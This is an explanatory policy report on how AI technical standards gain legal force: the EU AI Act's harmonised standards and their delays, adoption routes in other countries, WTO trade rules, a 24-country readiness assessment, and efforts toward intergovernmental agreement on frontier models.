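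## Turning a standard into law in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act states what a high-risk AI system must achieve and leaves the technical details to voluntary standards written by private bodies. Authorities presume that a company following those standards has met the law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the Act takes this method from product safety law, unlike the EU's earlier laws on personal data and online platforms. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

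A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. It has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. After that, following the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers, an effect known as the presumption of conformity. By late October 2026 the Commission had cited only one AI standard in the Journal, EN 18286 on quality management.

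### From request to citation

| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Parliament and the Council set the essential requirements | Article 17 of the AI Act, published July 2024 |
| Request | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards | May 2023; revised June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in the joint committee JTC 21 write the text | Draft ready in October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies gather comments and vote | Opened 30 October 2025 |
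| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC approve the final text | 12 July 2026 |
| Publication | National standards bodies issue it | July 2026 |
| Assessment | The Commission compares the standard with the law and its request | Completed by October 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission publishes the reference in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

The date of the enquiry comes from Longterm Wiki, a reference site, and the dates of adoption and citation come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 is the legal act that cites the standard.

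The Commission made its first request more than a year before the Act became law, so the experts started work on requirements that could still change. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems early, but they do not vote or write the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together.

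In that review, the Commission used the checklist it planned to use for the final assessments. One criterion is that the text must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Another is that testers must be able to reproduce the tests, which the AI safety institutes found hard even with tests of school mathematics. A third is that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. This criterion suits standards for toys and machines better than EN 18286, which sets requirements for companies because Article 17 does.

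A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard if it thinks the standard does not meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the presumption is worth

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* explains that the standard supports Article 17. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

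The firm that sells the hospital triage assistant would need a quality management system because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. If the firm follows EN 18286 in full, an inspector must presume that it complies with Article 17 unless evidence shows otherwise. A firm that designs its own system can also comply, but it has to show how its procedures satisfy each part of the article.

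The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but no cited standard defines what is appropriate for an assistant that misses heart attacks. An inspector could therefore accept the firm's procedures and still find that its product breaks the law. The firm would have to justify its own error limit and test method until a standard on accuracy is available.

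For some biometric systems, a provider that has applied harmonised standards in full may assess its own system. Otherwise, an independent body must generally assess it.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, against Article 17 of the Act and rejected it. Citing the standard could have saved the EU time, since it was already on sale when the Act became law. But according to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the standard and the Act differ fundamentally on the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of a management system.

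The management system in Article 17 is meant to ensure that a product complies with the Act, which protects health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the triage firm set its own limit on missed emergencies, but the Act would also require the firm to show that this limit was acceptable for patients.

Because of the decision, companies that sell both inside and outside Europe may now have to follow two management standards, though some of the work should carry over. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has one set of definitions for management systems in general and another for the AI Act, so a company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will probably find part of the draft familiar.

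### Missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The first standard appeared in July 2026.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts, all already active in the committee, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard with a positive result in the public enquiry to skip the formal vote that normally follows.

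The main objection to these measures is that they weaken consensus. A few people finish the text, and the other experts see it only for information and final comments. Skipping the formal vote matters more, because the committee then leaves comments from the enquiry for the next edition. Suppose a consumer group shows that a draft on human oversight lets a company name an overseer who has no power to stop the system. If the enquiry is positive anyway, CEN and CENELEC could publish the draft with that flaw. The Commission would then have to catch the flaw before citing the standard, because citation would give companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity.

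CEN and CENELEC called the measures temporary and said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. Every draft still goes to a public enquiry. These points are a reasonable defence of the small drafting group, since large committees often leave the wording to a few people. They are a weaker defence of skipping the vote, because an enquiry has little value if nobody acts on the comments until the next edition.

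The measures have not produced quick results. On 21 October 2026, the standards on the other subjects were still in development, including those on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. EN 18286 was cited 349 days after its public enquiry opened. At the same speed, another standard would have to enter public enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk rules take effect. Skipping the formal vote would shorten the process, but companies also need time to put a new standard into practice.

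### The postponement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. For the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and emergency triage, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the regulation's introduction include the delayed standards and the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of rules would have applied.

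The same regulation reduces the number of systems that must meet the standards. Under the original Act, companies found it hard to tell whether an AI feature was a "safety component" of a product, a status that can make the feature high-risk. Lawmakers have clarified that a feature intended solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or better performance has no safety function. For example, an AI camera that stops a factory press when it detects a hand has a safety function, but software that only schedules the press to save electricity does not. The Commission can also limit the AI Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equal or better protection.

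Lawmakers did not legally have to wait for the standards, because harmonised standards are voluntary and companies could have shown compliance in other ways. But without them, a small firm with no specialist lawyers would have struggled to work out what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and different national authorities might have given it different answers.

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate, and these also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, because it valued the technical knowledge and consensus that standards bodies provide. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and it might publish guidance in the meantime.

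The postponement leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without the Act's protections for another 16 months. It also shows companies that slow drafting can help to delay the rules. Those that want a delay now have an incentive to slow the work, and companies' employees sit on the drafting committee. Outsiders would find it hard to detect deliberate delay because JTC 21's minutes are not public.

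### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that investigates lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards and that Big Tech firms were overrepresented in JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and it wanted consultants to be required to name their clients.

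The complaint relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it, and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting and check the result. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits sought free access to four harmonised standards. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people should be able to read the law for free.

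The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. It argues that a standard becomes part of the law only when the Official Journal cites it, so this duty does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants. On this view, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since 14 October 2026, but not the comments that shaped it. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in April 2026 that the Court had not ruled on documents from the drafting process (the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

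The two sides also disagree about who takes part. The Commission cited a survey that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. In the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This does not disprove the complaint, because independent experts may work for paying clients and a headcount does not show who proposes the wording. Outsiders also cannot check the detailed results, which are on a members-only platform.

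There is some evidence that groups other than large companies have real influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The European consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation has led the inclusiveness group since its creation in 2023. But their resources are modest. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 to cover standards for every kind of product and service, while a large technology company could spend more than that on AI standards alone.

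The Commission rejected applying its own expert-group rules to standards committees because those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflicts of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them. Although this is a good argument for keeping companies on the committees, it is a weak argument against disclosure, since a committee can name each expert's employer without removing anyone. The Commission also argued that releasing draft material would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. That is plausible for drafts, because the two organisations' members sell the finished texts, but much less so for a list of employers. In earlier answers to the campaigners, the European Commission (2025) also cited data protection, but asking experts for consent when they join could meet that concern.

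The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that its review of finished standards was meaningful, but suggested ways for it to encourage those bodies to be more open. The Ombudsman's office announced the suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions are not binding. The Commission could probably act on them most effectively through its next standardisation request, which could ask CEN and CENELEC to publish affiliations as part of the six-monthly progress reports they already have to submit.

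### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Harmonised standards could also cover general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Instead, it refers developers to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that explains how they can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risk.

| | Harmonised standard | Common specification | Code of Practice |
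|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | CEN and CENELEC | The Commission | Independent experts, with developers and other groups taking part |
| Presumption of conformity | Yes, once cited | Yes | No |
| Position in late 2026 | One for high-risk systems; none for general-purpose models | None | In use for general-purpose models |

A developer that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, while non-signatories have to show by other means that they meet the same legal duties. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but it does not give signatories the same legal protection. For example, if the Commission doubted that a signatory had properly assessed the risk of cyberattacks, the developer could not rely on a presumption that it had.

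The code's eighth commitment, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to assign four roles: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. If the risk is that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the head of the model team might own it, a specialist team might monitor it, and internal auditors might check the work of both and report to a board committee. Developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they have assigned these roles, and give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

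An auditor can check whether someone holds each role, but it is much harder to check whether a developer promotes a "healthy risk culture", which the same commitment also requires. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment and offers a detailed checklist for assigning the roles. Such a checklist could later form the basis of a testable standard.

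The Commission can have a code revised more quickly than a standard as frontier models change, because a code does not have to go through the European standards procedure. But the code has faced the same complaint about corporate influence as the standards. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups claimed large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules for advanced AI.

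The code's legal status is also unsettled. The Commission can give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by adopting a further legal act. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Ombudsman opened a separate inquiry in February 2026, partly into how the Commission was deciding whether to do this.

### What authorities can enforce now

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain uses of AI |
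| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
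| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the rules then in force on 2 August 2026, according to the EUbusiness article *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Since then, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

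As a result, the EU can already enforce duties on the developer of the model behind the triage assistant, although no harmonised standard explains how to meet them. The firm that sells the assistant can follow EN 18286 today, but the duty that the standard supports does not apply until December 2027.

The new bans also took effect without a harmonised standard. They cover image generators not designed to make abusive material if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's introduction mentions filters, refusal training and ways to report misuse. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse, but it gives no failure rate or test method. Two authorities could therefore disagree about whether the same generator is legal to sell.

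## Getting a standard adopted in other countries

Complying with EN 18286, the EU's quality management standard for AI, gives a company no legal protection in South Korea or Brazil. Each country decides for itself how much force an international or foreign standard has. The table lists six ways of giving a standard force, from weakest to strongest. The order is approximate, because a large government buyer can influence companies more than an obscure clause in a law does.

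| Route | What someone has to do | Sign of real adoption | Sign of a name on a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical national publication | The national standards body adopts the text, translates it if necessary and withdraws conflicting standards | Certificates and regulators' guidance refer to the current edition | The text is on sale, but no buyer or regulator mentions it |
| Official mapping table | The owners of two frameworks compare them line by line | Auditors accept one set of evidence for both | The table matches headings or covers an old edition |
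| Government purchasing | A ministry names the standard, the edition and the evidence it wants in its tenders | Buyers reject bids without the evidence | The standard is one of several "preferred" qualifications |
| Evidence of due care in court | A party persuades a judge that a reasonable company would have followed the standard | Judgments and insurers' terms rely on it | Only law firms' newsletters mention it |
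| Citation in law | A legislature or regulator names a text and says what following it achieves | Inspectors use it, and companies change their products | The law merely "encourages" the use of standards |
| Mutual recognition | Governments agree to accept each other's tests, certificates or approvals | Products enter the second market without a repeat test | The agreement has no list of approved laboratories |

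### Publication and mapping tables

A national standards body labels its version of an international standard to show how closely it follows the original. "IDT" means identical, "MOD" means modified, with the technical changes listed, and "NEQ" means not equivalent. The changes in a modified version matter to exporters because one altered definition can lead to a second audit. Publishing an identical version takes little effort and doesn't commit the government to anything. Japan, China and India have all published ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, but their rules on AI have little else in common.

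A mapping table, often called a crosswalk, lists the requirements of one framework beside those of another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, including one for ISO/IEC 42001. These tables can save companies a lot of work. Kyrychenko and colleagues reviewed more than 40 laws, standards and guidelines and found that a single AI decision can break several laws.

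Two requirements can cover the same subject but differ in substance. Under NIST's framework, organisations should have a way to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. A table comparing the two could reasonably match this with the stop-button rule in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. But Article 14 also requires the system to stop in a safe state, so a company that can only cut the power might meet NIST's requirement but not the EU's.

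A useful table would therefore show whether each requirement covers its counterpart fully, partly or not at all, and list the editions compared. Anyone who wants to rely on it can check a few rows by asking whether a real document, such as a test report, would satisfy both requirements.

### Government purchasing and the courts

In 2021 a US presidential order told federal agencies to improve the security of the software they buy. It promoted the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, and many suppliers began to produce one. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI standards to spread in the same way, because governments can set purchasing requirements without a treaty. But these requirements are also easy to reverse. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide rules on secure software that had followed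 the order, and left each agency to decide what to ask of its suppliers.

A purchasing preference is harder to withdraw when it is written into law. South Korea's AI Basic Act directs government bodies that buy high-impact AI to give priority to products that have had an impact assessment. Whether this changes the market depends on how much weight buyers give the assessment. If an assessed product wins only when two bids are otherwise equal, few suppliers will pay for an assessment.

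Courts can give a standard force without any government decision. When a patient sues over a harmful product, the judge may ask what a careful company would have done, and a published standard is evidence of that, though rarely conclusive. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm after setting out without working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. Similarly, a firm that followed ISO/IEC 42001 could lose if it had skipped an inexpensive test of whether its AI misses heart attacks.

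Some legislatures tell courts how much weight to give a standard. Under a 2025 Texas law, a company that discovers a violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. This gives companies a reason to look for their own violations, although the parties to a case may still argue about what "substantially" means.

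### Citation in law and mutual recognition

A law that cites a standard can name a particular edition or whichever edition is current. Naming a particular edition keeps the legislature in control, but the law will go out of date unless someone amends it. Citing the current edition keeps the law up to date, but it lets a private committee change legal duties without a vote in parliament. The law also has to specify whether following the standard is compulsory or just one accepted way to comply, as with harmonised standards in the EU.

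California's 2025 law on frontier AI refers to standards much more loosely. It requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but it names no standard, so each developer decides which ones are relevant.

Mutual recognition can apply to tests or to approvals. If countries recognise only each other's tests, their rules can still differ. A Korean laboratory could test a triage assistant against EU requirements, and European authorities would accept the result. Article 39 of the EU AI Act permits this for assessment bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU. Recognising approvals goes further, because one country accepts another's judgement that a product is safe, as the members of the 1958 Agreement do for cars. For AI, countries would first need requirements precise enough for two laboratories to get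 the same result.

### What trade law requires

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives countries a legal reason to use international standards. The agreement, an annex to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, applies to mandatory product rules, which it calls technical regulations. It doesn't cover the specifications that governments set for their own purchases, and it doesn't oblige a country to regulate AI. Locks (2023), in slides published by JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, explained that WTO members may pursue legitimate aims "at levels they consider appropriate".

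If a country regulates and a relevant international standard exists, Article 2.4 requires the country to use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for its rule. The country is exempt if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim, for instance because of fundamental technological problems. If the rule could significantly affect trade, and either departs from the standard or has no relevant standard to follow, the country must notify other members while the rule is still a draft and take their comments into account.

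A WTO dispute over tinned sardines established what it means for a rule to use an international standard as "a basis". The EU allowed sellers to use the name "sardines" for only one species, while the international food standard allowed it for others with a description such as "Peruvian sardines". Peru complained and won in 2002. The WTO's appeal judges held that a rule that contradicts a standard does not use it as a basis. They also held that the complaining country must prove that the standard would have been effective and appropriate.

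If South Korea complained that Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on quality management, departs from ISO/IEC 42001, it would have to show that the standard could achieve the Act's aims. That would be difficult because ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company choose its own acceptable level of risk.

A country gets some protection if its rule accords with relevant international standards. Under Article 2.5, such a rule is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a challenger can rebut this. The presumption covers only rules that pursue aims named in the agreement, which are national security, preventing deception, and protecting health, safety or the environment. A rule on emergency stops for factory robots could qualify, but a rule against discrimination in recruitment software might not, because fundamental rights are not on the list.

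The agreement doesn't list the bodies whose standards count. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the appeal judges held that a standardising body must be open to all WTO members, so one that countries could join only by invitation did not qualify. ISO and IEC should meet this requirement more easily than the network of AI safety institutes, whose membership is small. This gives the institutes another reason to take their finished test protocols to SC 42.

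The duty to notify has already led to one exchange about AI. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, and in March 2022 China raised a formal concern, asking for a narrower definition of an AI system and objecting to letting authorities see source code. The EU replied that its definition had to cover future technology and that authorities would have to give reasons for any request to see code. The final Act still allows such access under strict conditions.

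Discussions in the WTO's technical barriers committee matter more because the WTO's appeal body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can file an appeal that nobody will decide. The committee still meets, and the WTO's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025) records that in October 2025 the committee was preparing sessions on critical and emerging technologies.

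### Whether the agreement covers AI models

The agreement applies to goods, and no WTO ruling has settled when AI counts as one. If a manufacturer builds the triage assistant into a patient monitor, the monitor is a good. If the hospital pays to use the same assistant through a website, it is probably buying a service. The software firm that pays for access to the underlying model is probably buying a service too. A model that anyone can download free of charge fits neither category well. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, noted in a trade paper (IPU (2026)) that companies can embed frontier models in both goods and services.

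A country's duty to use international standards depends on whether AI is traded as a good or a service. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers goods. Services come under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in which international standards play a smaller part. There they are one factor in judging certain domestic rules, mainly in sectors that a country has agreed to open to foreign suppliers. A government might therefore have to base its rules for AI in medical equipment on an international standard but have much more freedom in regulating the online version. For this reason, *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* tests the EU AI Act against both treaties.

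Even for goods, some AI requirements may fall outside the agreement, which covers a product's characteristics and the production methods related to them. A limit on a diagnostic device's errors clearly concerns the product. In a dispute over seal products, the appeal judges required a sufficient link between a production method and the product's characteristics, and a duty to run a management system may lack that link. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, consists mostly of management-system requirements.

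*EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) concludes that WTO rules are not suited to governing AI, and finds that the EU was not promoting AI governance in its own trade and digital agreements. Such an agreement could state that the duty to use international standards applies to AI services as well as goods, which would settle the question between the two partners.

### How six countries use international AI standards

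| Country | Use of international AI standards | Main domestic document | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST maps its framework to them | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Not by itself, though some state laws refer to it |
| China | Publishes some as national standards and writes many of its own | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | The framework is guidance; separate rules and mandatory standards bind |
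| South Korea | The law tells the government to cooperate with international standards bodies | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Yes |
| Japan | Publishes some as national standards and maps its guidelines to NIST's framework | AI Guidelines for Business 1.2 (March 2026) | No |
| Singapore | Maps its testing framework to them and proposes new ones | AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework | No |
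| India | Publishes some as national standards | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | No |

American law has required federal agencies since 1996 to use suitable voluntary standards where practical, instead of writing their own. NIST's framework is free, so other countries can borrow it more easily than a standard that companies have to buy. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models and works on standards. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a comparison of 24 countries, lists an initiative on standards for AI agents that CAISI launched in February 2026. SC 42 has barely begun to plan work on agents, so other countries may map their rules to an American text before an international one exists.

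Of the six, China uses standards most forcefully. Under a 2024 technical document that later became a national standard, providers of public chatbots must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. People must check the answers to at least 1,000 of these, chosen at random, and find at least 90% acceptable. Providers use these tests in the safety assessment they need before a public launch. The unacceptable answers include political content that ISO standards don't address, so an ISO certificate cannot replace the Chinese test. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is broader and covers risks such as loss of control, but it is voluntary. China also promotes its approach abroad, including through an intergovernmental AI organisation launched in July 2026.

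South Korea and Japan both have general AI laws. The Korean law places duties on companies, including those that offer high-impact AI, and these duties could later refer to standards. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and sets no penalties, so companies can choose whether to follow its guidelines. A mapping table is probably more useful to a Japanese exporter than to a firm that sells only in Japan, because the exporter can reuse its work for American customers.

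Singapore's market is too small for it to expect foreign companies to adapt to its own rules, so it tries to get its methods into international standards, as with ISO/IEC 42119-8 on testing generative AI. If SC 42 adopts its testing method, Singapore's companies will already know how to use it.

India, which the World Bank classes as a lower-middle-income country, publishes ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, as an Indian standard. It also has its own standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems, published in 2023 by its Telecommunication Engineering Centre. Wasi and colleagues cite this standard as an example of combining thresholds with scenario tests. For a country with few specialists to spare, it is sensible to adopt the management standard unchanged and write its own tests for problems that foreign tests would miss, such as bias between groups that American datasets don't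 record.

### An assessment of 24 countries

A World Internet Conference comparison published in November 2026 assesses how ready these six countries and 18 others are to deal with the risks of frontier AI. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and combined the answers into 22 indicators, graded from S, the highest, through A to D. An S or an A counts as evidence of "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reached that level for standard-setting, and about a quarter did for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

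| | Standard-setting | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Facts checked | Has national AI standards; is a participating member of SC 42; has a certification or testing scheme; has updated standards since 2024; has a public plan | Has an official channel; has a legal duty to report; covers near misses; shares information; has handled specific incidents since 2024; has responded to incidents in public databases |
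| Needed for an A | The first two facts and any one of the others | The channel, the duty and a public record of handling a specific incident |
| Countries with S or A | About two-thirds | Around a quarter |

Part of this difference comes from the criteria. A country can get an A for standard-setting by publishing ISO's AI vocabulary as a national standard, joining SC 42 and issuing a plan, even if no company has to follow any standard. An A for incident reporting requires a law and proof that officials have used it. The standard-setting result therefore mostly reflects formal steps, and the incident-reporting result is better evidence of what happens in practice. Fewer countries would probably have passed the standards indicator if it had required that a regulator rely on the standards.

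The names of the indicators can also mislead. Fewer than 30% of countries reached an S or an A on the indicator that covers the mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and enforcement across borders. This figure is weak evidence about mutual recognition, because a country can earn an A through investigations and rulings that involve foreign companies, even if it recognises no foreign certificates.

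The World Internet Conference relied on public information up to 31 August 2026. A "no" means its researchers found no evidence, so a country that handles incidents confidentially looks the same as one that does nothing. Countries with well-organised government websites have an advantage. The report warns against treating the results as a ranking and gives no overall scores.

The organisation is based in Beijing and grew out of an annual, government-backed conference in China. The writing group came from the organisation and other Chinese institutions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge academic, was one of the three leaders of the programme that produced the report, and contributors included BSI and Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. The criteria may favour some regulatory systems over others. For example, no country can get more than a C for tracking AI systems unless it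 has a registration or filing scheme. China has one, but a country that relies on lawsuits after the event may not. But the report publishes its criteria, so other researchers can change any they disagree with and repeat the assessment.

### A common format for risk information

Wasi and colleagues propose a way to reduce repeated paperwork without asking countries to agree on the same rules. Each AI system would have a "risk manifest", a machine-readable file with standard fields for its version, purpose, training data, performance, fairness, energy use and known limits. Another field would map the system to the laws of each country. Regulators would apply their own thresholds to the same information, so a company would report its fairness score only once, even if one country required 0.9 and another 0.8.

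The strongest argument for a common format is that countries can agree on one more easily than on an acceptable level of risk. There is also a reasonable answer to the objection that standards favour large companies, since small firms already struggle most with several incompatible sets of rules. Under the proposal, major versions would come out every few years to keep up with technology, with local extensions allowed in between. These extensions could make the rules incompatible again if every country added its own compulsory fields.

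The paper's comparison with software components has limits, because a component is either in a program or not, while a performance score depends on how someone measured it. Three AI safety institutes at first got different scores from the same model on school mathematics, and a manifest could list any of them. The paper acknowledges that better evaluation methods are necessary, and its design lets auditors repeat the tests. A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered a score since the company signed the file, but not that the company was honest about the score.

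The short example, a file describing software for healthcare triage, shows that a tidy file can omit the most important information. It gives two fairness scores, energy use and a warning that the software is not validated for children. It does not include how many emergencies the software misses, although the full design has a section for accuracy. The file's legal field places the system under "MANAGE", one of the four functions in NIST's framework. But a company carries out those functions for every system, so the entry gives a regulator almost no information about the risk.

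A manifest would be more useful for facts that are easy to check. If the developer of the model behind the triage assistant had to issue a new manifest with every version, the software firm's computers could detect a change and block the new version until the firm had repeated its emergency test. The firm would still need a contract or rule to keep the old version running in the meantime.

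## Reaching agreement between governments on the most capable models

Committees can write international standards for quality management or medical software because thousands of organisations know the subject and can compare their experience. But only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier models, and much of the evidence about the models' dangers is secret.

Suppose SC 42 wanted to limit how much help a model may give someone trying to make a pathogen. Its experts would need to see what happened when biologists tried to get that help from existing models, but the same records could show a criminal which questions to ask. Intelligence agencies may know what attackers can already do, but they would not share it with 48 national bodies. Governments can agree on who may see such evidence and how to protect it. A voluntary standard can't do that or make a developer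 open its model to outside testers.

National security also makes governments cautious about such agreements. A model that finds flaws in software can help a country protect its own hospitals or break into another country's. A government is unlikely to hold its companies to a strict limit if it suspects that a rival is ignoring it, and a committee that drafts standards can't reassure the government that the rival is complying.

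Some rules, such as those on the security of model weights and on shutdown procedures, can be set before governments reach agreement. Political agreement matters most for capability thresholds, testers' access to models and what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

### Which countries should agree first

A small group of willing countries can move fastest. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Seven weeks later, five of those countries and four others signed the Paris Declaration. A small group can also share confidential test results more safely than a large one, but the leading developers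 may be based outside it.

A universal body would include the countries that use frontier models but don't build them. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue for a system centred on the United Nations, because single countries struggle to control a technology that crosses borders and none can escape its effects. They report that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The OECD monitor behind these figures relies on news reports, so part of the increase probably comes from greater press attention.

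Political interest has grown. In 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's main week of speeches, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But 193 governments would take a long time to agree on a threshold, and few developers would show all of them how a model helps with a cyberattack.

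The third possibility is a deal between the United States and China. It would include the home governments of nearly all the leading developers, and it could be short. In November 2024 the two countries' presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a narrow military point with nothing to verify, but it shows that they can agree on something. A limit on civilian models would be much harder because each side would want to check what the other was training. Relations have not been moving toward agreement either. Brookings, an American think tank, titled its July 2026 briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

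It is probably best to start with a small group of governments, as long as the United States and China can later use its technical work without joining. Both countries can similarly use the global car rules without accepting other countries' vehicle approvals.

### Who signed in Paris

The French president's office published the declaration of 9 November as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The next day, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories, but the official list on Government.nl has nine of each.

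| | On the official list | Among those missing |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone | The United States, China, Germany, India, Singapore, South Korea |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot |

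The European Commission is not on the list either, although its president signed the September call. Others can still join the declaration.

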